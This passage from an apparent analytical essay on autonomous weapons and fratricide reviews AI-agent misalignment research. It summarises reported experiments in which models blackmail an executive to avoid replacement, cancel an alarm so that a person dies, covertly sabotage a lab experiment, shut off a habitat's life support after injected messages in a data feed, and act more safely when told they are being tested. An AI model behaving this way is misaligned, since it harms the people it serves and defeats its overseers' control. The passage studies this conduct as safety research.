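The bill would also create a central database of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. The Patriot units of 2003 did not tell each other about the false tracks they saw, and *Gettysburg*'s crew did not properly report the faults in their IFF. Near misses are valuable because shootdowns are rare. The relative uncertainty in an estimated accident rate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of events, so 50 near misses give an estimate about five times as precise as two shootdowns. Near-miss data can be used this way only if the near misses have the same causes as the accidents and crews report their mistakes honestly, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment.

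The bill assigns much of the testing it requires to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds that year.

The bill had not reached the Senate floor in June and seems not to have become law by the end of November. The draft provides for a new robotics command, and Vincent reports that in a memo of 30 November the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation for its own version of that command. Until a bill passes, the human judgment rule remains a policy that the defence secretary can change.

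### The Geneva review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a campaign for a binding treaty. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough.

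The conference gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out "an international instrument". States will decide only afterwards, and by consensus, whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", which is fair in that the experts now have a text to produce. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

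How much the instrument could protect a state's own troops depends on its drafters' approach. If they mainly explain how the present law of war applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia would probably prefer, the instrument will, like that law, contain almost nothing about a force's own members. A rule that a person must be able to supervise and stop every autonomous weapon would protect anyone in the weapon's path, whichever side they were on.

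States need a treaty less to protect their own soldiers than to protect those of other countries. A government that fields a weapon prone to fratricide suffers the losses itself and can fix the weapon without waiting for its rivals. Allies have a stronger reason to agree on rules. The safety of the American crews shot down over Kuwait in March depended on another country's equipment, training and rules of engagement, which a Pentagon directive could not have changed.

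## Tests of whether AI agents harm the people they work for

In 2023 a US Air Force officer described a test that never happened, in which a drone killed its operator because he kept calling off its strikes. Since then, researchers have run experiments in which AI agents had the chance to harm people they worked for or had a duty to protect. All of these people were simulated, but some models harmed them in most trials.

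### A simulation that nobody ran

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about an AI drone at a London conference in May 2023. According to The Irish Times (2023), the drone's task was to destroy enemy air defences, and it earned points for each threat it killed. When the operator sometimes told it to leave a threat alone, "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. In IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, he adds that a reprogrammed version lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send orders.

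The Air Force denied the story after it spread. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, that he "mis-spoke". The War Zone quotes him as saying that the idea came from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". The society added a correction to its website on 2 June, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

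Hamilton also said nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He was right that a badly designed scoring system can reward an AI for killing its operator, but only experiments can show how often real systems behave that way.

### Why a penalty for killing the operator is not enough

A hypothetical drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It can reach ten sites and may attack each one unless the operator forbids it. He will forbid four. The table shows the drone's score under four scoring rules. In the bottom three rows, the drone silences the operator before he sends any message.

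| What the drone does | No penalty | Minus 100 for killing the operator | Minus 100 for killing him or destroying the tower | Points only for sites he approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys him | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills him | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroys the communications tower | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies where his radio cannot reach | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The drone loses 10 points for each veto, so it gains 40 by silencing the operator. A penalty for killing him changes the score only in the row where he dies. The designers can add a penalty for attacking the tower, but the drone still gains by flying out of range. They would have to anticipate every such method.

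In the first three columns, the operator's silence counts as permission, as it does when a Patriot battery is in automatic mode. The last column works better because the drone earns points only for sites he approves, so it gains nothing if he is dead or unreachable. It could still score 100 by misleading him into approving all ten sites, and it could do nothing useful if the enemy jammed his radio.

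The table assumes that the drone can discover these options. A system that learns by trial and error in a simulator will not learn to kill an operator if the simulator doesn't contain one. But an AI agent built on a language model can read about a situation it has never encountered and work out who is keeping it from its goal.

### The office experiments

In 2025 Anthropic studied what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues its own aims against the people it works for. Its researchers gave models a fictional company's emails and, in many versions of the test, a reason to expect that the company would replace the models. In one scenario, a model could blackmail the person responsible for the replacement by threatening to reveal an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent,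 and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

In another scenario, the model could let an executive die. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, the executive is stuck in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and an automatic call goes out to the emergency services. The call has to pass through the model, which monitors the company's alerts and can cancel any it considers unimportant. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that models often took the lethal option, and that the researchers behind the scenario called it "egregious" and "highly improbable".

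This resembles the drone story, since the executive stands between the model and its goal, but nobody had given the models points for staying in service. Anthropic researchers later looked for the cause in their own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the models had learned little about how to behave when they could take actions. The models tended to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to continue it as a fictional AI might. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

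Training has since reduced this behaviour, at least in scenarios like these. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which cut its average rate of misconduct in three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting cut it to about 3 per cent. The three tests did not include the lethal scenario. The researchers also warn that training on close copies of a test can stop the misconduct in that test without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after such training, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

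Researchers therefore learn less than they used to from repeating the old scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes reruns of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, in which the models mostly refused. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

Some of the original researchers built new scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) and ran each one 20 times per model. In one scenario, a model worked for an AI laboratory and had objected to the laboratory's experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, and only once. Several others often interfered openly, without permission.

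In a second scenario, the agent worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself from his investors. Many models helped him alter the records. In one run, GPT-5.5 instead passed facts from his files to a lawyer and, after he told it to stop, warned the investors. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help further and done nothing more, because a model that is wrong about its user's guilt could seriously harm him. A military agent that came to believe its commander was committing a crime might also act against him, though for a very different reason from the drone's.

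*ManagerBench (2025)* made models choose between a physically harmful action that met a business goal and a safe one that did not. Many consistently chose the harmful action, even though their harm ratings agreed with people's, so teaching them to recognise harm would not have helped.

### A crew that depends on an agent

The experiment most relevant to friendly personnel, *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026), put AI agents in charge of life support for four people in a simulated lunar habitat. Their instructions gave them a standing duty to keep the crew alive. They worked up to 24 shifts of four simulated hours each. From the seventh shift, an attacker's messages appeared in a data feed that the agent had to read. The attacker could not touch the equipment or falsify the sensors, so the crew were in danger only if the agent switched something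 off, and the agent could switch it back on at any time.

Habdank ran 893 trials and kept 720 after technical checks. In 38 full-length trials without an attack, no agent shut down life support. In 35 trials with an attack, the whole crew died while the agent kept life support off. The results depended heavily on how the agent's instructions described the source of the messages. The table covers trials in which the instructions described it as a trusted source of the agent's own assignments.

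| Model | Trials | Shut down life support | Still off at the end | Whole crew dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original instructions | 16 | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6, three variants, longer instructions | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6, three variants | 33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 never shut down life support in 13 trials that varied how the source of the messages was described. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 shut it down in five of ten trials, though no one died. Grok 4.7 refused in all six trials in which the instructions described the same messages as coming from a peer.

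Habdank also tested whether agents protect lives more firmly than they follow ordinary procedures. In a second set of trials, the messages asked them only to skip a redundant check. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one. With the trusted source, GPT-5.6 left life support off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 trials but skipped the check in only 5 of 17. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agent could check the harmless message against its own instructions more easily, and Habdank had spent longer refining the lethal ones. Models that refused both requests, such as Claude Sonnet 5, provide no evidence either way.

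The samples are also small. One shutdown in 33 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per cent, and no shutdowns in 13 trials with up to 23 per cent. Habdank chose messages that had worked in development, mostly against Grok, and did not adapt them for the newer models. GPT-6 may be much safer than GPT-5.6, or it may have a weakness that nobody looked for.

Even so, the experiment identifies a danger that the drone story leaves out, which is that an enemy can persuade agents that their duty no longer applies. These agents had nothing to gain from the crew's deaths, and no operator was obstructing them. Habdank's trials make Senator Gallego's warning about enemy deception more credible, although they involved no weapon. They also suggest, as Habdank recommends, that an armed force should decide outside the model which sources can change a duty to protect life.

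### Tests in military settings

In the newest military test, described in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI asked models to mark targets in drone and satellite images. Most of the drone scenes came from an artificial battlefield modelled on eastern Ukraine that included soldiers, medics, journalists and villagers. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In real satellite images of Minab, Iran, many models marked the school that an American strike had hit in February.

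Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half the models identified targets when researchers first asked, and almost all did after the researchers described the task differently. Anthropic's models were among them, according to Wilkins (2026) in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, although the company had fought the Pentagon over the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

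In another part of the test, models reported whether they could see people in drone images. Strikes followed, and the models then saw pictures of the casualties. Most models kept reporting after seeing these pictures. In one run, GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations, and 20 of its reports led to a picture of the aftermath.

Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models found targets, whether they complied with the law of war, or how they would perform in real military systems. Its main findings are about civilians and soldiers out of the fight, not friendly troops. But if a model marks wounded soldiers as targets when asked, an army could not rely on it to spare the army's own wounded, and would need a separate way to keep friendly positions off the target list.

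AI models have also disobeyed orders in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 test of 12 models, now outdated, in which some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and they argue that nobody yet knows what causes such escalation. Until the cause is known, an armed force can hardly predict whether changing the model or its orders would prevent the escalation.

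### How much a staged test can show

These tests can be criticised for using situations built to produce bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues say that they searched for failures and adjusted scenarios to particular models. The rate of harm in such a test applies only when the situation arises. If an agent does harm in half of such situations but meets one in every million tasks, it does harm once in two million tasks on average. Even at that rate, an army whose agents performed a million tasks a day would have a case every two days.

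Executives are seldom trapped in airless server rooms while an AI controls the alarm. But if the part that matters is an order that stops the AI from completing its mission, a military agent would often face the same situation, because commanders often call off attacks.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average answer was about 21. When he added a sentence telling them that this was a test of their alignment with human values, the overall average fell to 7, and every model's own average fell too. The added sentence was unusually blunt, and the models were rating an imaginary war, not fighting one. But the result suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is.

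Suspecting a simulation could also make a model more likely to harm the victims, if it treats them as fictional. Grok 4.7 referred to Habdank's habitat as a simulation in 54 of 72 trials before any attack began, so its shutdowns may not show what it would do to real people. But suspicion cannot fully explain the shutdowns. Grok shut down life support in all six trials with the trusted source and in none of the six with the peer, though it had called the habitat a simulation in five trials of each group.

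A staged test in which a model harms the people it works for is better evidence than one in which it doesn't, because it shows that the model can behave that way under some conditions. A model may pass only because the researchers tried the wrong scenario or because the model detected that it was being tested.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft proposed a rule for conflicts like the drone's. Its draft code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It covers Microsoft's in-house AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of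 conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026), and the company asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

This would settle which of the drone's aims comes first. A drone that followed the code would leave the four forbidden sites standing and accept a score of 60 points. Its designers would not need to list every way of silencing an operator. A model in the office scenario would accept its replacement and let the emergency call through.

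Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how reliably a model would follow it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models behaved better after learning the reasons for a rule, which gives some grounds for optimism, but their work also shows how easily a company can train a model to pass a familiar test.

Obedience also protects people only if the agent can tell who has the authority to give it orders. Grok 4.7 shut down life support because it accepted an attacker's messages as its assignment. If a genuine commander orders fire on a vehicle carrying a captured soldier, a rule of obedience favours carrying out the order. The code would not have prevented the shootdowns of 2003 either, because a machine that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile is not circumventing a rule.

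Friendly personnel can also die when an autonomous system fails its task. If an air-defense battery may fire only with an operator's consent and the operator is unconscious, a system that follows this rule will let an incoming missile hit the base. The rule may be the right one, but people who adopt it accept those deaths in advance.

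## Arguments about giving a machine authority over friendly lives

Microsoft's draft code would make a machine keep to its rules, but people still have to decide what those rules should be. Writers disagree about how much authority a machine should have when friendly lives are at stake. Some would give it none, and others would let it stop a shot but never fire one. Others would let it fire by itself under narrow rules fixed beforehand, when a person would be too slow, and a few would give it authority wherever it makes fewer mistakes than people. Most of these writers had enemies and civilians in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a force's own troops.

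### A person who can answer for the death

The best-known argument for leaving the decision to a person concerns blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who are surrendering. It has not mistaken them for anything else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom a court should try:

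- The programmers may have warned the buyer of the system's limits, and they could not predict what a machine that learns would do.
- The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose this target.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow thinks respect for the dead and their relatives requires, at a minimum, that somebody can be held responsible for each death in a war. He thinks it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. A force presumably owes its own members at least as much respect as it owes the enemy.

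Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that form and revise their own aims. He grants that existing systems are like long-range artillery, where whoever orders the fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. An officer who switches a Patriot battery to automatic mode can be held responsible for the result in the same way.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that somebody would be to blame even with those machines. Sparrow had compared the machines to child soldiers, who make choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller reply that the adults who arm child soldiers are plainly responsible for the killings. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*,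 propose that a person of high enough standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does.

Simpson and Müller have the better argument about blame. But a general's promise to take responsibility means little if, as after the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the public cannot find out whether anyone was held accountable.

A stronger reason for requiring a person is that people can refuse. On 7 October 2023, many Israeli pilots were reluctant to fire at vehicles that might hold hostages, even after their orders allowed it. A machine with the same orders would have fired unless someone had programmed an exception. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if the machines obey the rules of war better than people do. Refusal is an unreliable protection, though. The tank commander near Nir Oz fired despite suspecting that his own soldiers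 were in front of him, and a crew with ten seconds to act has little time to reconsider.

### A machine that can only stop a shot

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, want AI that can suppress an attack but never begin one. A person picks the target. The weapon then checks the target area for protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender, and abandons the attack if it unexpectedly finds any of these. They also want future military AI to avoid fratricide. Their design is much simpler than a machine that reasons about everything the law permits, and a fault in it cannot cause an attack that no person ordered.

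A check of this kind might have saved Nathan White. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker detected an F/A-18 instead of the expected ballistic missile, and a rule to turn away from anything that did not match the original target could have stopped it. The same rule would probably not have saved the Tornado, because its transponder was not transmitting and a machine would have had no sign that it was friendly. Galliott and Scholz's design also would not protect a captive whom a commander had already decided to endanger, because the weapon reacts only to what the people who chose the target did not expect.

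The main objection to a machine veto is that holding fire can also kill friendly troops. Suppose the veto stops nine in ten wrong shots but also mistakenly stops one in 50 right ones. With two wrong shots and nine right ones, as in Iraq in 2003, it would stop an average of 1.8 wrong shots and only 0.18 right ones. In a war with two wrong shots and 900 right ones, it would stop the same 1.8 wrong shots but let 18 real missiles through.

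An enemy might also learn to trigger the veto. Galliott and Scholz answer that faking a protected symbol is illegal and that repeated fakes would be noticeable. They discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that software identified them as speed limit signs, and a later one in which a different type of software did not make that mistake. An encrypted IFF reply would be harder to fake, but a friendly aircraft cannot always send one.

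The designers must also decide whether an operator can overrule the veto, which he would have to do within seconds. If he cannot, the machine has considerable authority even though it never fires, because it makes the final decision on whether the people on the base get any protection.

### Rules fixed before the danger

When a decision must be made within seconds, people may decide better by setting a rule a month earlier, as engineers do for destroying a stray rocket. This also largely avoids Sparrow's problem, since the machine does not choose its own aims.

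Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains why such rules have to be narrow. In his account, people control an autonomous system by predicting what it will do where it is used and by correcting it when it goes wrong. When there is no time to correct it, control depends entirely on the prediction.

His example is three weapons that home on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A larger drone with several missiles might search for 8 to 24 hours. If all three mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM would endanger few places besides the one it was fired at, the Harpy could hit any one radar in its area, and the larger drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

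A rule meant to catch every threat is hard to keep narrow. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, point out that air defence systems look for a broad range of flight profiles. A narrow profile would miss a missile that flew slightly slower than expected or came from another angle. The Patriot criteria were so broad that the Tornado happened to meet them.

The condition that a person has too little time to decide can also come to cover more cases. Sparrow expected faster weapons to pressure armed forces to remove human approval, since a side that waited for it would lose. How much time a crew has also depends on earlier decisions, such as where to place the radar and how many batteries to buy, so a commander's own service may have caused the lack of time he cites.

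Some rules would be unacceptable however carefully people wrote them. The German court would not let parliament authorise in advance shooting down hijacked planes with passengers aboard, and more time to draft the law would not have changed its decision.

### Setting the firing threshold

Bertuccelli's comparison of a missed missile with a mistaken shot fits a general formula. Let *p* be the chance that a track is hostile, *D* the loss if a real threat gets through, and *F* the loss if the battery hits a friend. Holding fire then costs *p* × *D* on average, and firing costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Firing costs less when

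*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

If a friendly jet carries two people and the threat would also kill two, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the threat would kill 50, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent, or one in 26. If the battery fired on 26 tracks at that threshold, it would on average destroy 25 friendly jets and one real threat, killing 50 aircrew to save 50 people on the ground.

Many commanders would reject that exchange. A commander who insists on even odds before firing, when 50 people are in danger, acts as if *F* were 50, which counts each member of the jet's crew as much as 25 people on the ground. He could have reasons for this. Pilots might stop flying near a battery they distrusted, or an ally might withdraw its aircraft. But no engineer can calculate the right figure from radar data. Whoever sets *F* and *D* decides in advance how to trade some friendly lives for others, and the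 machine only applies that decision.

People can make this choice without writing down either number. Designers who broaden a system's profile of a missile lower the threshold for treating any aircraft that resembles one as a missile. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system has to reach its "tolerance level". They compare it to the strength of a bridge, which engineers could always increase at greater cost. Somebody has to judge how much strength is enough. Simpson and Müller treat this as a moral judgment as well as a technical one, and say public authorities are responsible for regulating it.

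The formula leaves out several things that matter:

- An interceptor can miss. If it is half as likely to stop the threat as to hit the jet, the 4 per cent threshold rises to about 7 per cent.
- Waiting may be better than either firing or giving up the shot. The RAF's board thought the Tornado's track would probably have changed its label if the crew had held fire.
- The value of *p* may be wrong. *Gettysburg*'s captain would have passed almost any threshold, because he believed that no friendly aircraft were still flying.
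- Adding up lives hides who bears the risk. The same total can come from small risks to everyone or from large risks to a few pilots.

The formula also covers only cases of mistaken identity. If the crew know that a track is friendly, *p* is zero, and under the formula they should always hold fire. A better estimate of *p* does not help in deciding whether to sink a boat with a captive aboard or shoot a comrade who is attacking others.

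### Fewer mistakes than people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, would judge machines by comparing them with soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects machines to behave better than people, though not perfectly. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that if they do behave better, there might even be a "moral imperative" to use them.

Two of Arkin's reasons apply well to friendly fire. A machine does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. An unstaffed battery facing the Tornado could have waited and risked losing its radar. A machine also need not fit new information to an earlier conclusion. Arkin has the *Vincennes* in mind, but this reason applies at least as well to *Gettysburg*. Much of his other evidence is less relevant. For example, he cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines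 in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging property needlessly. Such behaviour may come from anger and contempt, which seldom explain why a crew fires on its own aircraft.

Critics reply that a machine's error rate depends on where people use it. Suppose a machine wrongly fires on one friendly aircraft in 10,000 when the transponder works and one in ten when it does not. A crew does so in one case in 2,000 and one in 50 respectively. The totals then depend on how often transponders fail:

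| Transponders that fail | Machine's wrong shots | Crew's wrong shots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 aircraft | 1 in 1,900 aircraft |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 aircraft | 1 in 680 aircraft |

In a test with well-maintained aircraft, the machine would prove more than twice as safe as the crew. In a war with more failures, it would be over three times as dangerous, although neither the machine nor the crew had changed. Patriot's automatic mode had a similar history, since its logic came from a system built for nearly empty space. Brookings also uses Patriot's record in 2003 to warn that automation can introduce new types of error as well as remove old ones.

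Arkin partly allows for this, because he wants machines to outperform soldiers "under comparable circumstances". He also lists "daunting problems" that remain, including how to recognize targets better and how to make clear who is responsible for a machine's actions. His standard is reasonable if testers apply it to each setting separately, but then a machine that passes has authority only for one place and period, and loses it when conditions change. The comparison should also include a crew with a machine's help, because a machine that outperforms an unaided crew may still do worse than the two together. Scharre prefers such teams wherever possible.

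Some objections would hold even if the machine outperformed humans in a fair comparison. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, takes the case for autonomous targeting in particular settings seriously but still finds it disrespectful to the people killed. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, rejects the charge that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to be lawful, which he thinks rests on a misreading of the rule against attacking civilians. Even if he is right, that rule does not protect soldiers from their own side's mistakes.

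### What a supervisor can control

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, note that people with very different opinions agree on keeping weapons under human control. Those people may mean different things by human control. Jovana Davidovic of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, argues that most policy proposals are too vague about what sort of human involvement they call for and why. Someone who is there to take responsibility may need only to have approved the rules, while someone who is there to catch mistakes needs time and information during the engagement.

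Bode and Watts tested the claim of human control by cataloguing 28 air defence systems and examining accidents involving four of them. They found that automation had turned operators from controllers into monitors, who often had only seconds to use a veto. They argued that real control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, to know enough about the situation around them, and to be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it.

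The crew of *Gettysburg* did not meet the first two conditions because they did not know about the IFF fault or the returning jets. Training can help with all three conditions, but Bode and Watts think it has limits. Hawley doubts that people can stay vigilant enough for the job at all.

One of Bode and Watts's cases is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down in Iran's own airspace in January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq, and the battery's crew had heard that cruise missiles were coming in reply. According to Iran, an operator tried to get permission to fire but could not reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because its software should not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile.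 If so, the operator had full control of the trigger but lacked the time and information to use it well, and removing the automation would not have provided either.

They studied accidents in detail but not the occasions when an operator stopped a bad shot, so their evidence cannot show how often supervision works. Someone may have stopped such a shot at *Gettysburg*'s third target. Still, their conditions test control better than asking whether a person could have pressed a button.

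A 2026 article on The Cove describes the same difficulty with newer AI. In its example, a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds. The article says published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for such a decision. It proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. It also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes.

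These steps would make it harder to approve a strike without thinking, but the commander still would not know what 0.94 means. The figure can serve as *p* in the formula only if somebody has checked that about 94 in 100 such recommendations turn out to be right. Even then, he would want to know whether the other six targets were empty trucks or friendly ones.

### One fault in every machine

Scharre worries most that identical machines will fail in the same way. People make mistakes too, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. A software fault or a successful hack could affect every weapon of a type, which he warns could lead to "mass fratricide".

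A fault shared by many machines can be more dangerous than their average error rate suggests. Suppose 100 batteries each have a 1 per cent chance of firing on a friendly aircraft on any given day. That makes one wrong shot a day on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one day is about one in 13 million. If they all come from a shared fault that appears one day in 100, the average is still one a day, but all 100 batteries fire on the day the fault appears. A force that could survive occasional losses could be crippled by losing so many aircraft at once.

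Human approval can interrupt such a series, because somebody can stop approving shots after the first mistake. The Navy's experience in the Red Sea supports Scharre's point. The fleet had an IFF fault, but crews with different information did not all make the same mistake as a result.

People's judgments vary less, however, when an army trains them all to trust the same display, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews before 2003. Approval from 100 such crews might add little protection against a shared fault.

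CNA's 2018 report *AI and Autonomy in War* considers the risk of fratricide from the commonly discussed dangers of autonomy to be low, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process of planning and checking. That is a fair answer to stories about robots that turn on their owners without warning, but it is less reassuring about ordinary faults, since parts of the larger process around both Patriot and *Gettysburg* had stopped working. Limiting how many shots a battery may fire before a person reviews the results would help with either kind of failure, but it would leave the battery exposed in a mass attack, when it most needs to keep firing.

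### Risks that soldiers have accepted

One defence of these rules is that soldiers accept danger when they join, including some danger from their own side. A pilot knows that air defences make mistakes, and she also benefits when they protect her base. Conscripts have not accepted this danger, but they share the benefit.

Simpson and Müller offer a test that does not depend on anyone's actual consent. They ask whether people exposed to a new weapon face less risk than they would without it, and whether the risk is as low as the technology allows. They wrote about civilians facing an enemy's robots, but the test also works for a base with 1,000 ground staff and 100 aircrew. Suppose that without a battery each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying in an attack, and that the battery has two possible settings:

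| Setting | Expected deaths | Risk to each ground worker | Risk to each aircrew member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No battery | 11 | 1% | 1% |
| Loose | 4.2 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Strict | 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The loose setting saves the most lives but more than doubles the danger to aircrew, who could reasonably object to bearing that risk for everyone else's safety. Under the strict setting slightly more people die, but everybody is safer than with no battery. The test therefore favours the strict setting, while a commander who only counted deaths would choose the loose one.

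Soldiers accept unequal risks. Aircrew, for example, will fly a mission far more dangerous than work on the ground when a commander sends them. They usually know roughly what the mission involves and can prepare for it, but a pilot who has never heard of the loose setting cannot take account of it.

Accepting a risk of mistakes is also different from agreeing to be sacrificed deliberately by one's own side. A sailor might accept a rule for sealing hatches because it protects him when the fire is elsewhere. He might accept a rule about capture for similar reasons, but he would need to know whether it allowed a warning shot or a tank shell. A general willingness to face danger does not show which rule he would accept, because equally brave soldiers might give different answers.

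Armed forces have good reason to keep some of these rules secret, because an enemy who knew which speeds and heights a battery ignored could send in missiles that matched them. But a force can keep the figures secret and still tell its aircrew that a battery is in automatic mode, that a dead transponder could make them a target, and which route is safest if theirs fails. It can also let a few officers who fly those routes see the settings and object to them. In Gaza in 2014, three versions of the Hannibal order were in force at once, so a soldier who had accepted one version might have been captured under another.
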